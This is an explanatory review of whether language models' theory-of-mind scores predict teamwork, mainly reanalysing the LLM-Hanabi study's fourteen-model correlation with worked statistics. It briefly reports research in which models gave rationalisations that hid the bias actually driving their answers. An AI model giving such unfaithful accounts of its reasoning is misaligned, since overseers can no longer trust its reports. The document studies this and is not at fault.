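# Does higher theory-of-mind performance predict better collaboration in language model agents? Correlational evidence and its limits

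## What theory-of-mind tests measure and what "predicts" can mean

Theory of mind (ToM) is the ability to work out what another agent believes, knows, wants or intends. The term comes from psychology, where David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Developmental psychologists later built tests of it for children, and researchers have recently given similar tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers have also had several models work together as agents, which are programs in which a model chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. The practical question is whether a model that scores higher than another on ToM tests will also be a better teammate.

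It is reasonable to expect higher theory-of-mind performance to predict better collaboration, because teammates rarely know the same things. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game often used in this research, each player sees everyone's cards except their own and can pass information only through short hints about a colour or a number. A player who learns that two of their cards are red has to work out why their partner gave that hint at that moment. Before giving it, the partner has to guess how the player will interpret it. If either guesses wrong, the team can lose a card it needed.

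Studies of human teams also link ToM to better collaboration. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) found that groups whose members had higher ToM scores did better across a range of tasks, both online and face to face. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) cites three other studies of human teams in support of this link. How far it carries over to language models is a guess, because the test used in the 2014 study asks people to read mental states from a person's eyes, which has little in common with the questions researchers put to language models.

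### The false-belief test and orders of belief

Most of those questions come from one kind of story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) retells the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave to children in 1983. A boy called Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard, and Maxi goes out to play. His mother then takes the chocolate, eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. The test question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

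Maxi will look in the blue cupboard because he did not see the chocolate being moved. None of the three- to four-year-olds in the original sample pointed to it, compared with 57 percent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 percent of the six- to nine-year-olds. The test is difficult because children must distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is. A child who tracks only the chocolate points to the green cupboard. The Sally–Anne test, which is often mentioned in the literature on language models, has the same plot with different characters.

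Researchers sort questions about such a story by how many minds the answer has to pass through:

- A zeroth-order question is about the world. Where is the chocolate now? (Green.)
- A first-order question is about what someone believes. Where does Maxi think the chocolate is? (Blue.)
- A second-order question is about what one person thinks another believes. Where does the mother think that Maxi thinks it is? (Blue.)

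In the original story, the first-order and second-order answers are the same, so a solver can get the second-order question right without considering the mother. Suppose instead that Maxi watched through the window and his mother did not notice. Then Maxi thinks green, and his mother thinks that he thinks blue. The second-order answer now differs from the first-order one, but the first-order answer matches the zeroth-order one. A single story therefore shows fairly little, and benchmarks need many variants. *HI-TOM* (2023) uses deeper nesting, with questions such as where Anne thinks that Sally thinks that Isabella will look for the milk. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), each HI-TOM story has five questions, from order zero to order four, and each question has fifteen possible answers, so pure guessing would score about 6.7 percent.

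### Literal and functional theory of mind

A test-taker given Maxi's story has to report someone else's belief, whereas a teammate has to act on one. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) calls these abilities literal and functional ToM. Literal ToM is correctly stating or predicting another agent's beliefs, intentions or actions when asked. Functional ToM is choosing actions that suit what the other agent believes, intends or does.

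Both have a formal version. The literal score compares the partner's actual actions with the predicted ones, in the simplest case as a percentage of errors. The functional score is regret, the payoff that an agent misses over $T$ rounds by not giving the best possible reply to that particular partner:

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's payoff in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is the payoff of the best reply. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Playing paper earns 1 point every round. Picking at random earns 0 on average, so the regret is about 1 per round. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the next move of opponents that always played the same move correctly 96.8 percent of the time, but its regret was 0.971 per round, hardly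 better than random play. Acting on its own predictions would have reduced that to 0.048.

The choice between the two scores affects what a correlation with teamwork can show. Functional ToM is measured by regret. In a cooperative game with a given partner, the best achievable payoff is fixed, so regret equals that constant minus the team's payoff. Functional ToM would therefore correlate with team success almost automatically. The claim that models with higher *literal* scores make better teammates does need evidence.

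Researchers collect literal scores in three settings, each with its own weakness. Written stories are the easiest to use and have an answer key, but the famous ones are widely available online with their answers, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that most training datasets probably contain them. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1, both since superseded, answered perfectly on stories with the exact Sally–Anne plot but did far worse on randomly generated stories of the same length. Unprepared students averaged 96 percent on stories from the same generator.

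An experimenter can also question an agent in the middle of a game. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), for example, asked agents whether an absent teammate knew what was in a room. The agents create these situations as they play, so no training set contains them exactly and there is no ready-made answer key. Human annotators or a model judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) must decide what the right answer was. The ToM score and the team's result also come from the same games, so a game that goes badly for an unrelated reason can lower both.

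A test that asks a model to predict its partner's next action needs no judge, because the prediction can be checked against what the partner does. Riemer and colleagues scored their models this way. But accurate prediction does not require reasoning about minds. In their rock-paper-scissors games, a simple table that counted the opponent's past moves scored 97.4 percent, higher than any language model they tested in those games.

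### How researchers score collaboration

The other variable in the correlation is a measure of how well the agents did together. In Hanabi, players build five stacks of cards numbered 1 to 5, and the team's score is the sum of the top cards, at most 25. When a task has a definite goal, such as getting through a maze where two agents must agree on the moves, researchers record task success, sometimes with partial credit. For hidden-role games like Werewolf, in which a secret minority works against everyone else, the usual measure is one side's win rate, which depends on the opponents as well as the team.

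None of these is a fixed property of a model. R1 averaged 6 points in two-player Hanabi on SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark, but 14.2 in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), which used its own simple prompt. That difference is as large as many of the differences between models.

Then there is the question of who the partner is. In self-play, copies of one model play together; in cross-play, different models do. If $J_{ij}$ is the score when model $i$ takes the first seat and model $j$ the second, the results for $K$ models fill a square grid. The average self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, and the average cross-play score is the mean of everything else:

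$$\overline{SP}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}J_{ii}\qquad\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}$$

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives these formulas for agents that learn by trial and error, with partners from separate training runs, but the arithmetic is the same for language models. A large gap between the two averages indicates that agents rely on conventions that strangers do not share. Specialised Hanabi programs, for example, scored about 24 points with their training partners and much less with unfamiliar ones.

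Language models seem less brittle here. When Ramesh and colleagues mixed a stronger and a weaker model, the team's Hanabi score reliably fell between the two models' self-play scores. Which model speaks first can still matter, though. In the maze task of *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

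Self-play makes a correlation harder to interpret because replacing the model replaces every member of the team. A higher score might come from reading hints better, giving better hints, or making fewer blunders with the cards. Copies of one model may also interpret each other's hints correctly because they share the same habits, without inferring anything about each other. Cross-play with a fixed partner would better isolate one model's contribution but would require many more games.

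### Pearson's r by hand

The studies summarise the link between the two scores with Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With $x_i$ for the ToM score of model $i$, $y_i$ for its team score, and bars for averages,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

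Here are five invented models. Their ToM scores average 70 and their team scores average 10.

| Model | ToM score | Team score | ToM minus 70 | Team minus 10 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 8 | −20 | −2 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 6 | −10 | −4 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 14 | 20 | 4 | 80 |

The products add up to 160. The squared ToM deviations add up to 400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400 = 1,000, and the squared team deviations to 4 + 16 + 4 + 0 + 16 = 40. So $r = 160/\sqrt{1000 \times 40} = 160/200 = 0.8$.

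A product is positive when a model is above average on both scores or below average on both, and such models raise $r$. The units of the scores don't affect $r$. Multiplying every team score by ten would leave it at 0.8, so a high $r$ does not mean that a few extra ToM points bring a large gain in teamwork. If every model had the same ToM score, as can happen when all of them have memorized the Sally–Anne story, the denominator would be zero and $r$ would be undefined. Each row of the table is one model, so playing another thousand games would make the five data points more precise without adding any new ones.

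### Three readings of "predicts"

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Hanabi*, found an $r$ of 0.76 between first-order ToM scores and game scores across fourteen models, and they call first-order ToM "a far stronger predictor of success" than second-order ToM. "Predictor" is an ordinary statistical word, but readers can take it in senses that need quite different evidence. Shmueli (2011) writes in *To Explain or to Predict?* that conflating prediction with explanation is common across many disciplines.

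In its weakest sense, "predicts" means that the two scores are correlated across models. The calculation above shows whether this is true for models A to E. Extending the claim to language models in general requires a reasonably varied set of models and a confidence interval, which is the range of true values compatible with the sample at a stated level, usually 95 percent.

A more useful reading of "predicts" is that a ToM score helps forecast how a new model will do in a team. The line fitted to the five invented models gives 10 team points at a ToM score of 70 and adds 160/1,000 = 0.16 for each ToM point above that, so a sixth model with a score of 75 should get 10.8. Testing such forecasts requires running the sixth model and more new models, then comparing the errors with those of a forecast that is easier to obtain, such as one from a general reasoning benchmark. The original $r$ doesn't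 measure accuracy on new models, because it was calculated from the same five models used to fit the line.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a test of roughly this kind, though its predictor is the shape of the agents' conversation, not ToM. A regression fitted on 350 results from same-model pairs was used to forecast how much mixed pairs lost by having to coordinate. The forecasts correlated at 0.66 with the actual losses. Testing on new pairings is less demanding than testing on new models, but it is still stronger evidence of prediction than a correlation within one sample.

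For people building agents, the most important reading of "predicts" is causal, meaning that raising a model's ToM would improve the team's result. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) treats this as a separate task from prediction, because it concerns what would happen if the world were different. In its example, a past hospital stay may help predict which heart patients will die, but that doesn't mean refusing to admit patients would save lives. Similarly, a ToM score could be useful for choosing a model for a team even if training the model to score higher would not improve the team's result.

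Adding more models to the table would not show whether inferring a partner's intentions improves play. The same five points, or five hundred like them, could also arise if general ability, whatever makes some models better than others at most tasks, raises the ToM score and the team score separately. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove more generally that if two states of the world generate the same data but differ in the quantity of interest, no estimation method can converge on the right value in both, however much data of that kind it gets. Telling the two explanations apart takes further assumptions or a different kind of data. The most direct kind comes from an intervention, a deliberate change to one factor with the rest held constant.

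*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) compares 200 pairs of games that share a model, set-up and random seed. The agents' prompts include an explicit record of beliefs in one game of each pair but not in the other. The good side won 20.5 percent of games without the record and 39 percent with it. Because both games in a pair use the same model, differences in general ability between models cannot explain the gap. But the experiment changes the agents' prompts, not their skill at inferring beliefs. Testing the effect of that skill would require improving it, for instance by training, and checking that the training had not also improved the model's other abilities.

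## Fourteen models playing Hanabi

The correlation of 0.76 comes from *LLM-Hanabi*, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2025. They had fourteen language models each play 30 to 50 games of Hanabi in teams of five copies of the same model. The agents wrote down why they gave each hint and how they understood the hints they received. A language model scored how well these statements agreed, and Liang and colleagues compared these ToM scores with the teams' game results.

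### The game and the teams

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour. It starts with eight information tokens and three lives, and on each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint, which costs a token. The player picks a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand.
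- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and a life.

After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had a final turn.

A team doesn't have enough hint tokens to tell players everything about their cards. It has 25 cards to play, and Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Hanabi Challenge* that it can give at most 29 hints in a game, each revealing only a colour or a number. Players get more information from a hint by asking why a teammate chose it. In one of the paper's examples, a player holds a playable red 1, and a teammate tells them only that the card is red. The colour alone doesn't show that the card is safe to play. But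 the teammate had little other reason to mention it, especially when they could have pointed out a useful blue 1 in someone else's hand, so the player can infer that the red card is playable.

Liang and colleagues give each of their five players five cards instead of the four in the published rules. Larger hands leave fewer cards in the deck, so the team has fewer chances to discard and recover hint tokens. By Bard and colleagues' method, a perfect five-player game allows at most 22 hints with four-card hands and 17 with five-card hands.

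On its turn, an agent received a text containing the rules, the height of each stack, its teammates' cards, what it knew about its own cards, the remaining tokens and lives, and the last ten actions. With five players, ten actions cover two rounds, so an agent could not look up who had given an older hint or when. The published prompt also mistakenly defines the number in a hint as "an integer from 0 to 4", although the cards run from 1 to 5. An agent that followed this literally could never give a number hint about a 5.

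| Developer | Models | Reasoning models? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B), Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 30B | Yes |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. All fourteen models wrote out some reasoning before every move because the prompt required it. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

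### How one hint becomes two scores

Suppose the blue stack has reached 2, and Player 0 sees a blue 3 in Player 2's hand. Player 0 spends a token and tells Player 2 which card is blue. In the same reply, Player 0 has to write a rationale for the hint, such as "This is the next card the blue stack needs, so I want Player 2 to play it," and a prediction of how Player 2 will understand it, such as "Player 2 will think the blue card can be played now."

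On Player 2's turn, the prompt includes the hint and an instruction to explain why Player 0 gave it, then to base the next move on that explanation. Player 2 might write, "Player 0 wants me to play this card," or "Player 0 wants me to keep this card because we will need it later."

The judge makes two comparisons. For the first-order score, it checks Player 2's interpretation against Player 0's rationale. For the second-order score, it checks Player 0's prediction against Player 2's interpretation. With the rationale fixed at "play it", there are four possible results:

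| Player 0 predicts that Player 2 will read it as | Player 2 reads it as | First-order score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play it | Play it | High | High |
| Play it | Keep it | Low | Low |
| Keep it | Keep it | Low | High |
| Keep it | Play it | High | Low |

The last two rows are odd because Player 0 gives a hint while expecting Player 2 to misunderstand it. A player who expects a hint to be understood will predict the interpretation they intended. The prediction then repeats the rationale, and the judge compares Player 2's interpretation with much the same statement twice. So the two scores overlap substantially by design.

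Both scores also depend on both players. If Player 0 gives a confusing hint, Player 2 may reason sensibly and still get a low first-order score, so that score doesn't measure only interpretation. This hardly affects how the models rank in self-play, because the same model gives and interprets the hints.

Expert players sometimes expect a teammate to misread a hint. In Bard and colleagues' example of a move called the finesse, a player tells a teammate about a red 2, knowing that the teammate will mistake it for a playable white 2. A third player, whose turn comes between theirs, sees that the hint makes sense only if they hold the red 1, and plays it before the teammate plays the 2. The team successfully plays two cards for one hint token. Under Liang and colleagues' scoring, the teammate would get a low first-order score for a misreading that the plan relied on. The third player, who made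 the most sophisticated inference, would get no score because only the player who receives a hint has to interpret it. This probably didn't affect the results much, given how these teams played, but it would matter for stronger teams.

### Results

Across the fourteen models, the game score correlated with the first-order score at $r = 0.76$ and with the second-order score at $r = 0.58$. Recalculating $r$ from the fourteen model averages gives the same values, so each data point is a model, not one of the 420 to 700 games.

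Game scores are out of 100, and the best team averaged about 30. Each of the 25 playable cards is worth 4 points, so the best team placed about 7.5 cards, roughly all five 1s and two or three of the 2s. Bard and colleagues report 24.89 cards for the best hand-written program in five-player games under the usual rules, and 15.26 for Rainbow, a program that learned by trial and error. With different prompts, Ramesh and colleagues got averages above 13 cards from reasoning models, including R1, so the set-up probably explains part of the low scores.

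The games were also short, with even the longest-lasting team averaging only 26 turns, or about five per player. The deck holds 25 cards after the deal, so emptying it takes 25 plays and discards, and the teams also used turns to give hints. Most games therefore probably ended when the team lost its third life. Under the published rules such a team scores zero, but Liang and colleagues counted the cards already on the stacks, as much earlier Hanabi research did.

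Scores in this study therefore mostly measure how far a team gets before its third mistake. A link with ToM is plausible, because a player who mistakes a hint to keep a card for a hint to play it loses the team a life. But a player can also lose a life without misreading anyone. Ramesh and colleagues saw a model play a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2, reasoning that this would add three points. A model that makes such mistakes will score badly however well it understands its teammates.

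### What agreement between two copies shows

The first-order score treats the hinter's stated rationale as the true reason for the hint, but language models don't always report their reasons accurately. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which a bias influenced models' answers, but the models generally gave rationalisations that didn't mention it. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were more helpful for predicting what it would do than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger.

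So the rationales probably contain real information and some error. If the errors were random, they would weaken the correlation, and the true link would be stronger than 0.76. But if weaker models describe their own reasons less accurately, they would get lower ToM scores even when their copies understood the hints.

Agreement is harder to interpret when both players are the same model. For example, a model that explained every hint with "this card is playable" would do so as both hinter and receiver, and would get high ToM scores without considering its partner.

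In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in much simpler games. Two copies of a model each chose an action once, without communicating. Most of the thirteen models did better than the standard game-theoretic benchmark for uncoordinated players when the copies earned more by choosing the same action. When they earned more by choosing different actions, several of the smaller models came close to the worst possible result because the copies kept making the same choice. Agents good at predicting their partner's choice should not have failed so badly. The stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better in both kinds of game, so shared habits are probably a bigger problem for the weaker models.

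Hanabi players can score well by following a shared code, without having to work out what their teammates had in mind. HatBot, one of the hand-written programs that Bard and colleagues tested, picks a recommended move for each teammate, adds up the numbers that stand for those moves, and uses the total to choose its hint. Each teammate can see the others' cards, so they can work out the others' numbers and subtract them from the total to find their own recommended move. HatBot's average score in five-player games is 22.56.

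The models in *LLM-Hanabi* had nothing so elaborate, but some may simply be more consistent than others. A model whose copies reliably give and interpret hints the same way would get higher ToM scores and lose fewer lives. Consistency could produce some of the correlation, but it might help little with an unfamiliar partner.

Newer models may depend less on having a copy as a partner. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs to play cooperative games. The models could test their programs only against copies. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 points with their own copies and 172 with programs from separate runs. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their own copies and −81 with agents from other training runs. However, the models writing programs were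 told to prepare for unfamiliar partners and wrote complete strategies in advance, while the agents in *LLM-Hanabi* chose their moves one at a time.

The model judge is another possible source of error. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time when it judged chat assistants. It also lists biases, such as rating answers higher for being longer or for sounding confident even when the content is wrong. Such judges are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring a single answer on an absolute scale, and the ToM scores are absolute. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the preference for long answers varies with the judge's model family, so a different judge might rank the fourteen models differently.

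These biases may be smaller here, because checking whether two short statements mean the same thing is a narrower task than rating a chat answer. Vagueness seems a more serious risk. Two statements can match perfectly without giving any information about the card, for example if both are "to help the team".

### Taking both scores from the same games

Liang and colleagues measured ToM and success in the same games, so a lucky or unlucky deal could move both scores together. Luck of this kind mostly averages out. Let $T$ and $S$ be a model's long-run averages for ToM and game score, and let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the averages observed over $n$ games. If the deals are independent, the expected covariance across models, which is what makes $r$ positive or negative, is

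$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{x},\bar{y})=\mathrm{Cov}(T,S)+\frac{c}{n}$$

where $c$ is the covariance that luck produces within a single game. After 40 games, only a fortieth of it is left. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the long-run averages are completely unrelated, with standard deviations of 10 points for ToM and 8 for the game score. Luck adds a standard deviation of 15 and 10 points respectively in each game, and these two kinds of luck correlate at 0.5. Then $c$ is 75, and 40 games per model would give an $r$ of about 0.02. Lucky deals cannot explain 0.76.

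Differences in the positions that teams reach are a bigger problem, because they affect $T$ itself and don't shrink with more games. Each model interprets only the hints that come up in its own games. A team that plays well keeps its stacks growing and its useful cards out of the discard pile, which may make the purpose of each hint more obvious. Bad play may lead to confusing positions where even a model that is good at interpreting hints would struggle. Success would then raise the ToM score, whereas the correlation is supposed to show that better theory of mind leads to success.

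The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Hanabi games typically open with hints about 1s, which are about the easiest hints to understand, since a 1 can start a stack. Weak teams had short games, so these opening hints probably made up a larger share of their hints. That would raise their ToM scores and hide part of a real link. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Short games also produce fewer hints to score. Suppose scores for single hints have a standard deviation of 30 points. A team that gives 4 hints per game over 30 games has 120 scored hints, so its average has a standard error of about 2.7 points. With 12 hints per game over 50 games, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. The true errors would be somewhat larger because hints from the same game are related. Pearson's $r$ still gives every model the same weight, including those with the least certain ToM scores.

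Giving every model the same positions and hints to interpret would avoid most of these problems. The researchers could then compare the ToM scores with results from separate games. The hints could come from a rule-based program such as FireFlower, which Bard and colleagues also included in their comparison. FireFlower follows written conventions similar to those of human players, so the reason for each hint is documented. Models would have to understand a partner unlike themselves, and researchers would not have to trust a model's account of its own motives.

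### Should developers prioritise first-order inference?

Liang and colleagues conclude from the two correlations that understanding a partner's rationale is "more critical than higher-order reasoning", and they recommend prioritising first-order ToM when developing collaborative models. The next section covers whether fourteen models are enough to establish a difference between 0.76 and 0.58. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that first-order inference matters more than higher-order inference.

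A noisier measure gives a lower correlation. If the game scores are exact, the observed $r$ equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the ToM score's reliability (the share of its variance that is not noise). If both kinds of ToM had a true correlation of 0.8 with the game score, reliabilities of 0.90 for the first-order score and 0.53 for the second-order score would produce observed correlations of 0.76 and 0.58. These figures are illustrative, but predictions about another agent's interpretation could easily be harder to score than the interpretations themselves.

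Timing might matter too. Player 2 interprets the hint just before deciding whether to play the card, so a mistake can immediately lose the team a life. Player 0's prediction affects the game only through the choice of hint, and even a good hint fails if Player 2 misreads it.

Self-play also makes second-order inference unusually easy. To predict how a copy will interpret a hint, the hinting model can consider how it would interpret the same hint. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses research which found that models are better at predicting the outputs of models similar to them. This shortcut would be less reliable with a different partner, and the ability to predict the partner's interpretation might matter more. A team of five copies is therefore a poor test of how much second-order inference helps.

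## How far a correlation from fourteen models can be trusted

Liang and colleagues report correlations of 0.76 for first-order ToM and 0.58 for second-order ToM, but they give no confidence intervals and do not test the difference between the two. Readers can calculate the intervals and test the difference from the average scores published for each model. The calculations below are not in the paper. They use the following averages, ordered from the weakest team to the strongest, with game scores out of 100.

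| Model | Game score | First-order ToM | Second-order ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.47 | 61.98 | 20.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.13 | 72.45 | 53.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.12 | 77.41 | 57.03 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 5.36 | 66.55 | 52.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.84 | 77.63 | 57.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.20 | 81.74 | 69.79 |
| Qwen3 30B | 19.60 | 72.60 | 54.47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.08 | 85.21 | 58.83 |
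| Qwen3 8B | 22.88 | 82.29 | 60.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.04 | 86.67 | 67.13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25.60 | 86.70 | 65.27 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.27 | 84.48 | 59.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.56 | 83.81 | 72.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.00 | 87.05 | 68.31 |

### The sample is fourteen models

Liang and colleagues had each model play 30 to 50 games "to ensure statistical significance". Playing that many games makes each model's average score precise. R1's scores, for example, had a standard deviation of 3.45 points from game to game, so its average over 40 games has a standard error of about half a point. But each data point in the correlation is a model, so the sample size is still only fourteen.

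Games could be used as the data points, but that would address a different question, such as whether R1's team did better in games where its players understood each other's hints better. That could be true for every model even if the models with high average ToM scores were no better at Hanabi than the rest. So a correlation across games can't replace one across models.

Machine translation researchers have had the same problem. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined how closely automatic scores for translation systems follow human ratings. Annotators had typically rated each system 1,500 to 2,500 times, but most language pairs had only 10 to 15 systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that this was too few systems to tell whether the automatic scores become less reliable as systems improve. The same caution applies to claims about differences between models in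 the Impostor Game, a later example with 90,720 games.

A confidence interval for $r$ takes one extra step, because $r$ cannot go above 1. If the true correlation is 0.9, a small sample can land far below it but only slightly above. The Fisher transformation stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so that the error is about the same size everywhere:

$$z=\operatorname{atanh}(r)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

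Before rounding, the first-order correlation is 0.7635, which gives $z = 1.005$. With $n = 14$ the standard error is $1/\sqrt{11} = 0.302$. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of $z$ runs from 0.414 to 1.596, which the tanh function converts back to an interval for $r$ of 0.39 to 0.92. The same steps for second-order ToM give 0.07 to 0.85.

These intervals are wide. The square of $r$ is the share of the variance in one score that a linear fit to the other accounts for. For first-order ToM, that share could be anywhere from 15 to 85 percent. The data suggest a positive link, but it could be modest or very close. Mistaking 500 games for the sample would give an interval of 0.72 to 0.80, about a seventh as wide, and make the strength of the link seem nearly settled.

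The intervals are already wide, but they should be somewhat wider. Fisher's formula assumes that the two scores follow a joint bell-shaped distribution and that the models are independent, and neither assumption quite holds here.

### A gap in the middle of the table

Six teams had game scores under 8 and eight had scores above 19, with none in between. Replacing each game score with its group's average would preserve 92 percent of the variance in game scores, and the difference between the groups supplies 86 percent of the numerator of $r$. So the correlation mostly reflects the higher average ToM score of the eight strong teams (83.6, against 73.0 for the six weak ones). It provides much less information about whether ToM distinguishes one strong team from another.

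Calculating $r$ within each group gives a less steady picture:

| Models included | Number | First-order $r$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Game score under 8 | 6 | 0.79 | −0.06 to 0.98 |
| Game score above 19 | 8 | 0.60 | −0.19 to 0.92 |
| Game score above 19, without Qwen3 30B | 7 | 0.25 | −0.62 to 0.84 |

Among the eight strong teams, Qwen3 30B accounts for most of the correlation. It has the lowest game score, and its ToM score is almost ten points below the next lowest. No single model has that much influence in the full set, where leaving out each of the fourteen in turn gives values of $r$ between 0.74 and 0.82.

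That check is only partly reassuring, because leaving out one model at a time cannot remove the effect of a whole group. In the translation data, Mathur and colleagues found that two systems produced nearly all of one correlation. For English to German, an automatic score called YiSi-2 correlated with human ratings at 0.92 across 22 systems, but at −0.01 without two very poor systems. YiSi-2 gave a low score to at least one very poor system, but it was useless for ranking the others.

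They identified outliers by measuring how far each system was from the median, in units based on the median of those distances. This avoids relying on the mean and standard deviation, which outliers distort. By the same rule and cutoff of 2.5 units, no Hanabi team's game score is an outlier. Llama 3.1 8B is an outlier on both ToM scores, most clearly on second-order ToM, where it scored 20.71 and every other model scored above 50. Yet removing it hardly changes the correlations, which become 0.74 and 0.58.

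#### Restricted range

The drop to 0.25 among seven strong teams looks like bad news for ToM, but a drop is what one should expect. Their first-order scores all lie between 82 and 87. When models barely differ on one score, that score can't account for much of the difference in the other. This is called restricted range. If $u$ is the standard deviation of the ToM scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group, and the relationship is otherwise unchanged, the expected correlation is

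$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^{2}+r^{2}u^{2}}}$$

Halving the spread of ToM scores would lower the correlation from 0.76 to about 0.50. For the seven strong teams, the standard deviation of those scores falls from 8.0 to 1.8, so $u$ is 0.22 and the formula gives 0.25, which is the observed correlation. The close match is partly luck, because the formula is for groups chosen by their ToM scores and these teams were mostly chosen by their game scores. Still, the low correlation is no evidence that the link disappears among strong teams. There is no good evidence that it continues either, because the interval from −0.62 to 0.84 includes strong correlations in both directions.

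This pattern is common in comparisons of language models. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared the rankings from many benchmarks and found that two benchmarks often agree well across a wide range of models but poorly among models of similar strength. They noted that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ranked fifteen models with nine automated tests of persuasiveness. For the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran themselves, which included all the small ones, and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Restricted range is only part of the reason, because some of the stronger models also refused the manipulative tasks. Even so, a correlation across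 weak and strong models may not apply to a choice between two leading ones.

#### Ranks as a check

Another check is to replace each score with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to 14 for the highest, and correlate the ranks. The result, Spearman's rank correlation ($\rho$), measures whether one score tends to rise with the other, even if not in a straight line. An extreme score affects it only through its rank.

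The rank correlations with the game score are 0.87 for first-order ToM and 0.80 for second-order, both higher than the Pearson values, so the positive link is not due to a few extreme scores. The rank correlations are higher partly because game scores stay low at first as ToM scores rise and then jump, a pattern that a straight line fits badly.

A rank correlation, however, gives the difference between 5.12 and 5.36 points the same weight as the jump from 7.20 to 19.60, even though the first difference is well within the margin of error for 40 games. According to Mathur and colleagues, in 2014 translation researchers stopped using Spearman's correlation in their annual evaluation of automatic scores because it heavily penalised swaps between nearly equal systems. A rank correlation is best read alongside Pearson's $r$.

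### Is the first-order correlation really higher?

Liang and colleagues base their advice to prioritise first-order ToM on the difference between correlations of 0.76 and 0.58. Each correlation is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that correlations this large would be unusual if the true value were zero, but that does not make the difference between them significant. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) describe a related mistake, common in neuroscience, of concluding that two correlations differ because one is significant and the other is not. A valid comparison has to test the difference directly, which their free software, *cocor*, does.

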